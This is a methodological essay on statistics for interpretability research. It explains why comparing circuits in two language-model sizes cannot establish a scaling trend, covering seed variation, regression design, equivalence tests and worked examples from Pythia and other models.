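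Bayat Makou and colleagues found reversed or missing correlations within models for 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, and for 66 of 80 pairs of structural and representational ones. They recommend reporting both pooled and per-model results. But per-model results can't measure an effect of size, because size doesn't vary within a model. In a study of size, each model provides one observation, no matter how many circuits a researcher extracts from it.

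### What matching can remove

Researchers can remove some confounds by choosing examples or training checkpoints that make the two models equal in some respect, but the models will still differ in other ways.

| What the researcher matches | How | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Use only those that both models get right | Confidence on those examples; the set favours easy ones |
| Training tokens | Compare checkpoints after the same amount of text | Loss, competence and tokens per parameter |
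| Tokens per parameter | Use an earlier checkpoint of the smaller model | Total tokens, loss and stage of training |
| Loss | Use an earlier checkpoint of the larger model | Total tokens, stage of training and possibly skill at the task |

Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the final checkpoints match on tokens. To match the final Pythia-1.4B on tokens per parameter, a researcher would use Pythia-160M's checkpoint at about 34 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that one head in Pythia-160M stopped acting as a name-mover at about 30 billion tokens, so a slightly earlier checkpoint might give a different circuit.

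To match two models on loss, a researcher has to use a checkpoint from early in the larger model's training, when it reaches the smaller one's final loss. If the larger model's name-mover heads are still forming at that point, its circuit might look small or incomplete because the model has had little training. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal skill at the task, since loss is an average over all kinds of text. A researcher can match on task performance instead, but the two models may then differ in loss.

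Two released models of different sizes can't be matched on training tokens, tokens per parameter and loss at the same time. If both have seen the same number of tokens, the larger one has seen fewer per parameter and will usually have a lower loss. A researcher can choose only which checkpoints to compare, but can repeat the comparison with checkpoints matched on each measure in turn. A difference that appears in all three comparisons is less likely to result from the amount of training.

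Matching models from different families is harder. Loss per token isn't comparable when the tokenizers differ, because they divide the same text differently. A uniform guess, for example, has a loss of about 10.8 with Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens and 11.9 with Qwen2.5's roughly 150,000, so a Qwen2.5 model with the same loss as a Pythia model would seem to have improved more over chance. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they can't make the training data the same by choosing different checkpoints or examples.

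Two models can also have equal accuracy but differ in competence. GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time on Huang's copying task, so a more confident model could score at most half a percentage point higher. It got none of the arithmetic questions right, so further damage couldn't lower its accuracy on that task. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which kept changing on both tasks. Researchers should treat two models that score near 100% as equally good at a task only if they also match on a measure like this.

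## What two model sizes can and cannot establish

Even with the confounds controlled, so that two models come from one family, share training data and are equally good at the task, any difference between them could come from peculiarities of those two models. The data can't distinguish this from a trend with size. The comparison can still support several narrower conclusions.

### The slope between two models

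A common way to describe change with size is a power law, in which a measure y is proportional to N^b, where N is the number of parameters. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b. For two models, the slope is

b = ln(y₂ / y₁) / ln(N₂ / N₁)

A slope of 0 means y stays the same as models grow, and a slope of 1 means y doubles whenever N doubles.

A line fitted to two points passes exactly through both, so it leaves no residuals (the distances between the data and the line). Researchers need the size of the residuals to calculate the standard error of the slope, and their pattern to check whether a straight line is the right shape.

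The slope between two model sizes can depend on which two are compared. For facts that all three Pythia models can recall, Venkatesh found that breaking recall took 135 ablations at 160 million parameters, 50 at 1.4 billion and 93 at 6.9 billion, so each pair of models gives a different slope.

| Models compared | Slope | Effect of a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 160M and 1.4B | −0.46 | Count falls by 65% |
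| 1.4B and 6.9B | +0.39 | Count more than doubles |
| 160M and 6.9B | −0.10 | Count falls by 20% |

The line through the two smaller models gives 24 ablations at 6.9 billion parameters, about a quarter of the number Venkatesh measured. For a hypothetical Pythia model with 70 billion parameters, that line gives 8 ablations, while the line through the two larger models gives about 230.

Adding the third model makes it possible to gauge the uncertainty in the slope, but three models are too few to estimate the slope well. The best line through all three has a slope of −0.12, and the points miss it by factors of about 1.2, 1.7 and 1.3. Fitting the line leaves only one degree of freedom, so the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −3.1 to 2.9 and excludes almost no plausible value.

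The slope also depends on the measure of size. Between the two smaller models, it is −0.46 using the sizes in the models' labels and −0.37 using non-embedding parameter counts.

### Why more prompts don't help

Running more prompts takes little compute and makes the measurement for each model more precise. With enough prompts, almost any difference between two models becomes statistically significant. But the test only covers these two trained models, while the researcher wants to know about models of these sizes in general.

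Trott describes this as a problem of samples and populations. A researcher interested in only one model can study it alone, but a general claim requires treating each model as one draw from a population of possible models. Running a thousand prompts on one model doesn't increase the number of models sampled.

We can split the measured value for a model into a trend and four kinds of departure from it:

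ln y = a + b ln N + size + seed + search + prompts

- The size term is whatever all models of that size share but the trend doesn't predict. Pythia-1B has a third as many heads as Pythia-410M, and retraining it would not change that.
- The seed term is what differs between training runs of the same size.
- The search term is the variation between circuits that a discovery method returns for one trained model.
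- The prompt term comes from the choice of example sentences.

The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads. Their absence could be due to either of the first two terms, but it would look like a trend if Pythia-160M were compared with only one larger model.

If a researcher trains S models of each size, runs E searches on each and uses P fresh prompts per search, the variance of the average at one size is

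V = σ²_size + σ²_seed / S + σ²_search / (S × E) + σ²_prompt / (S × E × P)

P appears only in the denominator of the last term. The table illustrates the effect using invented standard deviations of 0.2 for size, 0.3 for seed, 0.15 for search and 1.0 for a single prompt, all in natural-log units. The last column is the standard error of the slope between two models that differ 20-fold in size.

| Design at each size | Noise (√V) | Standard error of slope |
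|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 1 search, 100 prompts | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 1 run, 1 search, 10,000 prompts | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 1 run, 10 searches, 100 prompts each | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 10 runs, 1 search each, 100 prompts each | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Using 100 times as many prompts barely changes the result. Ten training runs help much more, but even an unlimited number would leave the noise at 0.2, because every run of a given size shares the size term. Only adding more sizes can average that term out. With one run at each of two sizes, a researcher can't estimate the size and seed terms, so the standard errors in the table would be unknown in practice.

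Extra prompts may not remove all of the prompt term. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject matter. The average Jaccard similarity between the variants' top 5% of edges ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. That is far above chance (about 0.03), but the overlap is incomplete, so ten thousand sentences from one template could give a precise measurement of a circuit that partly depends on the template.

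The search and prompt terms also vary between studies. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty.

Punzo and colleagues repeated their search for the circuit for living and non-living nouns with three random seeds and different examples, and the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds circuits in Gemma-2-2B to steer the model's behaviour, reports less overlap between circuits built from two samples of examples, with an edge similarity of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But the steering vectors from those circuits were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. So the noise also depends on which property of the circuit the researcher measures, and someone comparing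 sizes needs to know how noisy that property is.

Both studies call this a test across seeds, but their seeds affected only the search or the choice of examples, not the training of the language model.

### How much training runs differ

The best evidence on training seeds comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained nine new models at each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. With the original models, this makes ten runs per size. The new runs kept the dataset and training settings but changed the initial weights and how documents were shuffled into batches.

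Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across most runs of the same size, but the runs often gave different answers to the same questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option test is 25%, two runs chose the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Two models can therefore have nearly equal accuracy and still answer more than a third of the questions differently, so matching them on accuracy doesn't remove the effect of the seed.

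Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in their loss during training and lower accuracy at the end. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier by the same test. Someone who picked just one of the 410M runs at random would have a one in five chance of getting an unstable model, and might mistake its poor performance for an effect of size.

These results concern behaviour, and there is less evidence about circuits. Xu's six runs of a 51-million-parameter model each had between 4 and 6 important heads, a difference of up to 0.41 in log units. Between two sizes 20-fold apart, a true slope of 0.14 would produce the same difference. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares the attention scores of individual heads across retrained models. The paper warns against treating a circuit from a model trained on disease data as a definitive account of the disease unless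 the circuit recurs across seeds.

Some properties vary much less. Van der Wal and colleagues tested how well each model's activations encoded linguistic information such as parts of speech. The accuracy of these tests followed almost the same course during training at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads was similarly regular, but their location was much less so. One run per size may therefore be enough to study when a type of head forms, but not where.

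Several runs per size can't replace several sizes. Trott estimated how the timing and strength of previous-token attention depend on model size, using nine runs at each of four sizes, and found clear effects. The regression allowed for differences between seeds but not for peculiarities shared by all nine runs of one size. If such peculiarities exist, the standard errors are too small, because the regression counts all 36 runs as separate evidence about size. A straight line fitted to the four size averages would leave only two residual degrees of freedom.

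Seed variation is mostly unknown for larger models. *PolyPythias* has no extra runs above 410M parameters because of the cost of training. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but had not released the checkpoints.

### How often a trend appears by chance

Suppose size has no effect on a measure, and noise is equally likely to put the models in any order. With k sizes there are k! possible orders, and only one rises at every step, so the probability of a steady rise is 1/k!. If the researcher would also have counted a steady fall as a trend, the probability of finding a trend is twice that.

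| Sizes compared | Chance of a steady rise | Chance of a steady rise or fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 1/60 |

Any measurement will rise or fall between two models unless the values are tied. A finding that a circuit "grows with scale" between two models is therefore no better evidence than a coin toss, unless the researcher knows how large the noise is. It takes at least four sizes for a steady trend in a direction chosen beforehand to have less than a 5% chance of appearing by coincidence.

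Noise can reverse the order of results from two neighbouring sizes, so a break in the order doesn't disprove a trend. A steady rise over five sizes shows only that something associated with size, possibly the number of heads, has an effect.

More training runs at the same two sizes can give stronger evidence that the two designs differ. If ten runs of a large model all had higher values than ten runs of a small one, the probability of this happening by luck would be 1 in 184,756, which would be very strong evidence of a difference. But it would not show that a model of intermediate size would fall between them, or that a still larger model would have higher values still.

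#### More tasks on the same models

Researchers often test several tasks on the same two models, so the results may not be independent. If the larger model happened to develop a few dominant heads in this training run, its circuits might look more concentrated on every task. The probability of seeing this on all five tasks by chance could therefore be higher than 1/2⁵, or 1/32, which assumes that the tasks are independent.

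Suppose the differences on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5 because of such shared peculiarities, and follow a normal distribution. The chance that all five point in the same chosen direction is then 1/6, not 1/32. In general, T tasks with a correlation of ρ are worth

T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With ρ = 0.5, five tasks are worth 1.7, and no number of tasks is worth more than two. More tasks show how widely a difference between these two models extends, which is useful, but they don't add models.

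### When two sizes are enough

Two sizes would be a good design if the researcher already knew that the relationship was a straight line and how large the noise was. The standard error of the slope is

SE = σ / √(sum of squared distances of ln N from its average)

Models at the ends of the range contribute most to this sum. With noise of 0.4 in log units and a 20-fold range, two models at the ends give a standard error of 0.19 and five evenly spaced models give 0.17, so the three models in between hardly improve the estimate. If all the noise came from differences between runs, training two models at each end would give a lower standard error, 0.13, than training one at each of five sizes.

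The intermediate sizes are valuable because researchers usually don't know the shape of the trend or the amount of noise. Five models leave enough residuals to estimate the noise roughly. In a typical case, the 95% interval for the slope would be about ±0.54, compared with ±0.33 if the noise were known. With two models, the interval would be ±0.37 if the noise were known, but it can't be calculated if the noise is unknown.

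Models at the ends of the range are also the most likely to be unusual. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five models spanning a 20-fold range in size, from Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B. They describe Pythia-70M, which copies poorly, as a boundary case. Comparing only the smallest and largest models may seem the best two-model design, but half of its evidence would have come from Pythia-70M.

Some conclusions don't need a slope. The table lists what two sizes can establish, provided the measurements are reliable.

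| Conclusion | What the researcher has to find | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| These two models differ | A difference larger than the search and prompt noise | Whether size is the reason |
| A universal claim is false | One clear counterexample | Whether the claim is usually true |
| A mechanism exists at both sizes | Evidence in each model that the mechanism affects the task | Whether other sizes have it, and how its importance changes |
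| A prediction made beforehand succeeds or fails | A result at the second size that the prediction specified | Whether a rival explanation gives the same prediction |

Refuting a universal claim takes the least evidence. One pair of models can disprove the claim that a circuit always spreads over more heads in a larger model of the same family, if the larger model reliably uses fewer heads, whatever the cause. The pair wouldn't disprove the claim that circuits usually spread out.

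Finding the same mechanism at both sizes is also informative, especially when the sizes are far apart. If Pythia-160M and a model 40 times its size both use induction heads for a task, then the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being small. Seed variation matters less for this conclusion because it doesn't require comparing numbers. Seed variation matters more if one of the models lacks the mechanism, because another training run at that size might have produced it.

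A prediction is more valuable when it is specific, because it is less likely to be right by luck. The prediction that the larger model will have a more concentrated circuit has an even chance of being right by luck. A prediction that breaking the circuit will take 20 to 30 ablations is much less likely to succeed that way, and the line through Venkatesh's two smaller models would have failed that test at 6.9 billion parameters. The researcher also has to make the prediction before seeing both results, since it is always possible to find a line that fits them afterward.

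### Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which refers to meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word. They then checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were, using R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain.

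They measured this behaviour in nine Pythia models from 14M to 12B, but studied the attention heads of only two in detail. Performance had almost levelled off by 410M, which a comparison of two models would have missed. R² was 0.15 for Pythia-14M, 0.52 for Pythia-410M and about 0.57 for Pythia-12B. A straight line through the first two, with R² plotted against the logarithm of size, would give 0.90 for Pythia-12B, far above the 0.64 that the researchers use as the human level.

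Rivière and Trott looked in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, then tested those heads on altered sentences. In "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in Pythia-14M attended to "of", which suggests that it mostly attends to the previous token. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither head reliably attended to the clarifying word when that word was a verb. Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the clarifying word under all these conditions. However, it has 384 heads compared with Pythia-14M's 24, so it had 16 times as many chances to contain a head that passes every test.

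The researchers then set the heads' query and key weights to zero so that the heads could no longer attend selectively. Compared with disabling other heads in the same layers, this lowered Pythia-14M's R² by about 21% of its original value, averaged over training. In Pythia-410M it lowered R² by about 0.7%, a thirtieth as much.

Rivière and Trott suggest redundancy as one explanation. With 16 times as many heads, several could do overlapping work, so removing a few would matter less. This is plausible, and backup heads in the IOI circuit behave this way. But the experiment didn't test it, and several other differences could contribute to the 30-fold gap:

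- They disabled one or two of 24 heads in the small model, which is 4% to 8%. In the large one they selected six of 384, or 1.6%.
- The figure for Pythia-14M appears to come from layer 3, the same layer as the disabled heads. The figure for Pythia-410M is an average over all 24 layers, and later layers had more opportunity to make up for the damage. The effect was strongest in the first twelve layers and absent in the layer with the best R².
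- They chose the heads in Pythia-410M for attending to the clarifying word in many kinds of sentences, but tested the damage only on the original kind. As they acknowledge, the most versatile heads may not be the most important ones for those sentences.

To test for redundancy, one could disable the candidate heads in Pythia-410M one at a time and together. If the heads compensate for one another, disabling them together should do much more damage than the sum of the separate effects.

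Rivière and Trott also repeated the attention analysis on nine other runs of Pythia-14M, each with a different random seed. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half of these runs and in layer 4 in the rest. They didn't repeat the ablations on these runs, or any of the head analysis on other runs of Pythia-410M, so we don't know how much the 30-fold gap would vary between seeds.

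Their claims mostly fit this evidence. They write that larger models "may contain heads with more robust disambiguation behavior", and they don't assume that a result from one model holds even for another seed. The study supports the conclusion that both models have heads that attend to clarifying words, and that disabling these heads does more harm in this copy of Pythia-14M than in this copy of Pythia-410M. It doesn't establish that redundancy increases with size.

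### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the company's research on its Claude models, makes the broader claim that circuitry shared between languages "increases with model scale". When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and the model then expressed largeness in the language of the question. The evidence for an increase with scale is that Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

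The comparison used paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of translations, the researchers recorded which features were active anywhere in each version, then divided the number active in both by the number active in at least one. They calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and Haiku showed more overlap than the smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

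This is evidence that Haiku has many features that respond to meaning rather than to one language, and that by this measure it shares more of them between languages than the smaller model does. The word "increases" describes a trend, which a single pair of models isn't enough to establish. The summary doesn't give either model's parameter count, so readers can't use it to calculate how quickly sharing changes with size.

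Whether a doubling could be a coincidence depends on how much training runs of the same size vary. If their standard deviation were 0.4 in natural log units, two models with the same expected value would differ by at least a factor of two about 22% of the time. If it were 0.1, this would almost never happen. Testing more paragraphs would not show how much a retrained Haiku would differ.

The two models may also differ in ways other than size. If Haiku's training data contained more French and Chinese, or if the smaller model barely understood Chinese, we would expect less sharing in the smaller model for that reason alone. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests the effect of the data by retraining models with different proportions of English and other languages. It finds that the mix shapes the models' internal representations, but that shared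 multilingual representations form even when no language dominates. The language mix could therefore plausibly explain a difference in how much is shared, but probably not why sharing occurs at all. The feature dictionaries could also affect the measured difference, because each model needs its own, and a coarser dictionary might merge features that a finer one separates by language.

Finally, shared features aren't the same as shared circuitry. In the example about opposites, 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent groups were active for all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified circuits. The researchers confirmed the role of such features in Haiku by changing them and observing the answers. The comparison with the smaller model measured only which features were active, so it is evidence about representations more than about circuits.

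### GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B

Comparing two very different models makes a difference between their circuits harder to explain, but it can make a similarity more convincing. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-2 small with Gemma 2 9B, which has about 70 times as many parameters. The models also come from different companies, have different architectures and training data, and were studied with different sparse autoencoders.

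In both models, the features that responded most selectively to one kind of text mostly detected its form rather than its meaning. When the same content appeared in different forms, such as symbols and prose, the sets of selective features had an average overlap of only 0.15 in GPT-2 small and 0.18 in Gemma. Because the models differ in many ways, this shared pattern is less likely to depend on one company's architecture or data, but it could still depend on how sparse autoencoders work.

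The differences between the two models are much harder to interpret. Any given text activated about 1% of the features in GPT-2 small and between 7% and 38% in Gemma, and the 20 most active features overlapped more across forms in Gemma (60% compared with 19%). The paper describes Gemma's representation as denser, but the number of active features depends partly on how strongly an autoencoder's training penalises activity, so the same language model could look dense with one autoencoder and sparse with another. The paper's moderate confidence that its findings apply to other models seems reasonable for the shared preference for form, but too high for the difference in density.

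## Designing a study that supports a claim about scale

A study that supports a claim about scale needs at least five sizes from one model family, and the researcher has to make the main decisions before looking at the largest model. With five sizes, the researcher can detect only strong trends. A researcher with two sizes can still do useful work but has to claim less.

### Decisions to make before looking at the large model

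The researcher should first state whether the claim compares the circuits' components, algorithms, size or stability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends specifying an estimand, the precise quantity that a method targets, because words such as "circuit" and "mechanism" refer to different quantities in different papers. For example, "The IOI circuit grows with scale" leaves open which models the claim covers and how circuit size and scale are measured, while "In Pythia, the number of heads needed to keep 80% of the logit difference rises with non-embedding parameters" specifies all three.

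Next, the researcher develops the matching rule on the small models, writes it down and applies it to the large one without changes, because someone who adjusts the rule after seeing the large model can almost always find heads that fit. The procedure has to stay the same, but the numbers in it can differ between models. For example, the same ACDC threshold allows more divergence in a larger graph, so it is better to choose each model's threshold to reach the same faithfulness.

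### Choosing models and examples

All the models should come from one family. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with pooling public models instead. Newer models have different architectures, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks, so an apparent benefit of the architecture may come from the data. Comparing an old small model with a recent large one has the same problem.

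Every model also has to be able to do the task. König and colleagues point out that researchers can't study an emergent behaviour in models smaller than the size at which it appears. The researcher should set a minimum accuracy in advance and exclude models that miss it. The main analysis should use examples that every remaining model gets right. A second analysis, using all the examples each model gets right, would show whether the trend depends on the choice of examples, as it did in Venkatesh's data on factual recall.

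### Measuring each circuit

A study needs several circuit extractions from each trained model, each on fresh examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that detecting the small differences in overlap between their word-frequency conditions takes two to five extractions per condition. They ran three, which gave at least an 89% chance of detecting the difference in four of the five models. These figures apply to differences within a model, so they don't show how many model sizes a study needs.

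Random controls need repeating too. Xu tested nine random sets of heads in Pythia 1B. Copying accuracy was 36% with the first set removed, but averaged 8% across the other eight. Xu now recommends at least five random draws when an effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

If a model family has several training seeds, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure on each. The results should include both the number of components or edges and their share of the graph, since one can rise while the other falls. As well as measuring overlap between circuits, the researcher should test how they function. For circuits from the same model, they can test each circuit on the other's examples. For models of different sizes, they can ablate the matched heads in each model and check whether the effect on later steps is the same, using random heads from the same layers as a baseline.

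### Analysing the results

The analysis is a regression of log circuit size on log parameters:

ln y = a + b ln N + u + v + w

Here y is the size of one extracted circuit, b is the slope the researcher wants, and u, v and w are the size, seed and search terms from the previous section. The search term w also includes the effect of the prompts. A mixed-effects regression estimates b and these terms together. If every size has the same number of seeds and extractions, the researcher can get the same slope more simply by averaging ln y over each model's extractions, then over the seeds of each size, and fitting a line through the averages.

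In either case, the trained model is the unit of replication, and the uncertainty in the slope depends mainly on the number of sizes. As an example, the table gives slopes for the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied in five Pythia models, using one average per model and measuring model size in non-embedding parameters.

| Measure | Slope | 95% interval | Typical distance from the line |
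|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 0.31 | −0.39 to 1.01 | Factor of 2.1 |
| Share of the graph | −0.48 | −0.97 to 0.02 | Factor of 1.7 |

Both intervals include zero. If a researcher instead treated the 75 circuits as independent observations, the interval for the number of edges would shrink to about 0.22 to 0.40, and the circuit would seem to grow reliably with size. The extra precision would be false, because the circuits come from only five models.

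Much of the scatter comes from differences in the models' shapes. If the regression also includes the log of the number of edges in the graph, the slope for parameters changes from 0.31 to −0.16, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.19, and the typical distance from the fit falls to a factor of 1.2. In these models, the circuit's edge count follows the size of the graph much more closely than the number of parameters. This is weak evidence, because the regression fits three coefficients to five models, and the circuits' sizes also depend on the thresholds.

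### How precise the slope is

The 95% interval for the slope is the estimate plus or minus t times its standard error, where t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k sizes. With five evenly spaced sizes over a 20-fold range and noise of 0.4 in log units, t is 3.18 and the standard error is 0.17, so the interval is ±0.54.

The estimated slope would have to be above 0.54 to be distinguishable from zero, which means that the circuit grows fivefold while the model grows 20-fold. For an 80% chance of detecting a trend, the true slope would have to be about 0.7, or an eightfold increase in circuit size. A study with five model sizes would usually fail to detect a circuit's growth if it only doubled in size.

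The next table shows how the interval changes with the design. It assumes even spacing, and the rows with several seeds use the previous section's invented split of the noise.

| Sizes | Range | Seeds per size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20-fold | 1 | ±2.4 |
| 5 | 20-fold | 1 | ±0.54 |
| 5 | 200-fold | 1 | ±0.30 |
| 10 | 20-fold | 1 | ±0.31 |
| 15 | 20-fold | 1 | ±0.24 |
| 5 | 20-fold | 3 | ±0.38 |
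| 5 | 20-fold | 10 | ±0.31 |
| 10 | 200-fold | 3 | ±0.12 |

Fifteen training runs give a more precise slope when they cover fifteen sizes (±0.24) than when they cover five sizes with three seeds each (±0.38). For scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) also recommends training models of more sizes, each with its own seed, instead of several seeds per size. It warns that individual models can be misleading. In Pythia, the smallest models predicted the loss of larger ones poorly, and adding the 2.8B model could make predictions worse.

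Training several models of the same size with different seeds helps show whether one surprising model is typical of that size. A wider range of sizes helps only if the trend is a straight line over the whole range and the smallest models can do the task.

### Predicting the largest model

A more demanding test is to hold out the largest model. The researcher fits the trend on the smaller sizes, records a prediction for the largest with its uncertainty, and only then extracts that model's circuit. König and colleagues argue that experiments on small models can't show on their own that a result extends to larger ones, so someone has to check it at the larger size.

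The copying circuits show how such a test can be misread. A line through the edge counts of the four smaller Pythia models predicts about 2,260 edges for Pythia-1.4B, and the measured average is also about 2,260. This match was mostly luck. The 95% prediction interval runs from 11 edges to more edges than the whole graph contains, so almost any result would have counted as a success. When the same method is applied to the circuit's share of the graph, it predicts 4.7%, but the measured share is 2.8%.

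A successful prediction is informative only if its interval is narrow enough that the result could have fallen outside it. The prediction should also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming that the largest model's circuit will have as many edges as the next smaller one's. Predictions about structure can be more demanding than predictions about size. For example, the researcher could predict which types of head the large model will use, at what relative depth, and how much performance will fall without them.

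The held-out model shouldn't be too far in size from the others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent scaling laws for loss, each based on 128 training runs at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data but diverged when extended to much larger models, because small sampling errors grew with distance. Extrapolation over a factor of ten worked. A factor of ten is probably an optimistic limit for circuits, because loss seems to follow a smoother trend than circuit size and few circuit studies will have close to 128 runs.

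### Showing that circuits stay the same

A researcher who wants to claim that a circuit doesn't change with model size can use an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. The standard version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't support the claim, because a small or noisy study will usually fail to find one whether or not it exists.

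Suppose the researcher counts a circuit as stable if its size changes by less than a factor of two over a 20-fold range of model sizes. The slope then has to lie between −0.23 and 0.23. With five model sizes and noise of 0.4, the 90% interval is ±0.40, so the study couldn't establish stability even if the estimated slope were zero. It couldn't establish a moderate trend either.

Equivalence is easier to show for measures with less noise. One example is the accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits on data from other extractions, divided by their accuracy on the data they were extracted from. In the four larger models, the 95% intervals for this ratio all lie between 0.99 and 1.03, well inside a margin of 5% either way. The interval for Pythia-70M runs from 0.94 to 1.05, so it fails this standard, although the estimate is 0.99. These results are evidence that circuits extracted repeatedly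 from one model are interchangeable, but they don't show whether circuits from different models are.

### Published proposals

Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, part of an online framework for testing interpretability claims, proposes a specific test. The researcher finds circuits separately in GPT-2 small, medium and large (117, 345 and 774 million parameters), matches their components by role and relative depth, and calculates

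overlap = matched components / all components in the larger model's circuit

An overlap above 70% means the circuit is "scale-invariant", 40% to 70% means its core transfers, and below 30% means the circuit is probably an artefact of model size. The researcher also checks that the matched components are about equally faithful.

Finding each circuit independently and matching by role are both sensible. The fixed cut-offs are harder to defend, for several reasons:

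- If the small model's circuit has 20 heads, the large one's has 40 and each head can have only one counterpart, the overlap can't exceed 50%, even if every head in the small circuit has a match.
- Loose matching can produce high overlap by chance. If researchers matched heads only by tenths of depth, and each circuit occupied eight of the ten at random, the expected overlap would be 80%.
- Two extractions from the same model may not reach 70%. Repeated copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B share only about 56% of their edges, so by this standard the model's circuit would only partly transfer to itself.

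Mechanistic Validity also takes a steady change across the three sizes as a sign that the mechanism becomes more distributed, but noise alone would produce a steady rise or fall a third of the time. The test would be more convincing if researchers replaced the cut-offs with two baselines measured for each pair of models: the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated extractions.

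In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a stricter procedure with three stages. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on new models, then intervene on the mechanism with controls, and finally check whether the claim holds in new conditions without changing any settings. Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The chosen mechanism predicted the behaviour of 300 new networks well and passed all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of the 15 hypotheses Bugaud considered failed the thresholds set in advance, which suggests that blind tests can reject many plausible explanations.

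Registering predictions and freezing settings would work just as well for language models, but nobody can train a sample of 300 large language models to test one claim about a circuit.

### Cost and available models

Extracting the 75 copying circuits took 736 GPU-hours, about ten per circuit, for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The computation needed rises steeply with size because ACDC runs the model once for every edge. Pythia-6.9B has about 540,000 edges, nearly seven times as many as Pythia-1.4B, and each run takes about five times as much computation. One extraction would therefore take roughly 35 times as much computation as on Pythia-1.4B. EAP-IG would need less but did much worse on the copying task.

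Training new seeds takes far more compute than extracting circuits. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports using about 23,000 GPU-hours to train 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. That is about 1,150 GPU-hours per model, more than the pipeline for the 75 circuits requires. Biderman and colleagues trained each Pythia model only once because they estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

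Most researchers therefore depend on models that others have released:

- Pythia has the widest range of sizes with public checkpoints, and PolyPythias adds repeated seeds at five sizes, but only up to 410 million parameters.
- *DataDecide* (2025) trained models at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 different datasets, with three seeds.
- OLMo 2 has checkpoints at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which allows a held-out test at a larger size, but four sizes are too few for a precise slope.

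DataDecide looks like the best choice for a regression. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses seven of its sizes, from 7 million to 1.28 billion parameters, with three seeds each on one dataset. Under the same noise assumptions as before, this design would give an interval of about ±0.16. If only the four sizes from 190 million parameters up could do the task, the interval would widen to ±0.88, which is wider than the interval from five Pythia models with one seed each, so it would be worth testing which models can do the task before extracting any circuits. The amount of training also varies with size in DataDecide, and some checkpoints come from before the planned end of training.

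Trott acknowledges that few models have public seeds and checkpoints, and that the available ones aren't a representative sample because developers chose them for research or commercial reasons. He argues that this makes generalisation hard to study but no less important. He also argues that a study of where heads form doesn't need checkpoints from throughout training.

### With only two sizes

A researcher limited to two sizes should pick two models from one family that can both do the task, and use the pair to test a universal claim or a prediction made in advance. They should repeat the circuit extractions, test the causal role of the matched heads in both models, and report both counts and shares. A behavioural measure often takes little enough compute to run on the sizes in between, which would at least show whether performance changes steadily.

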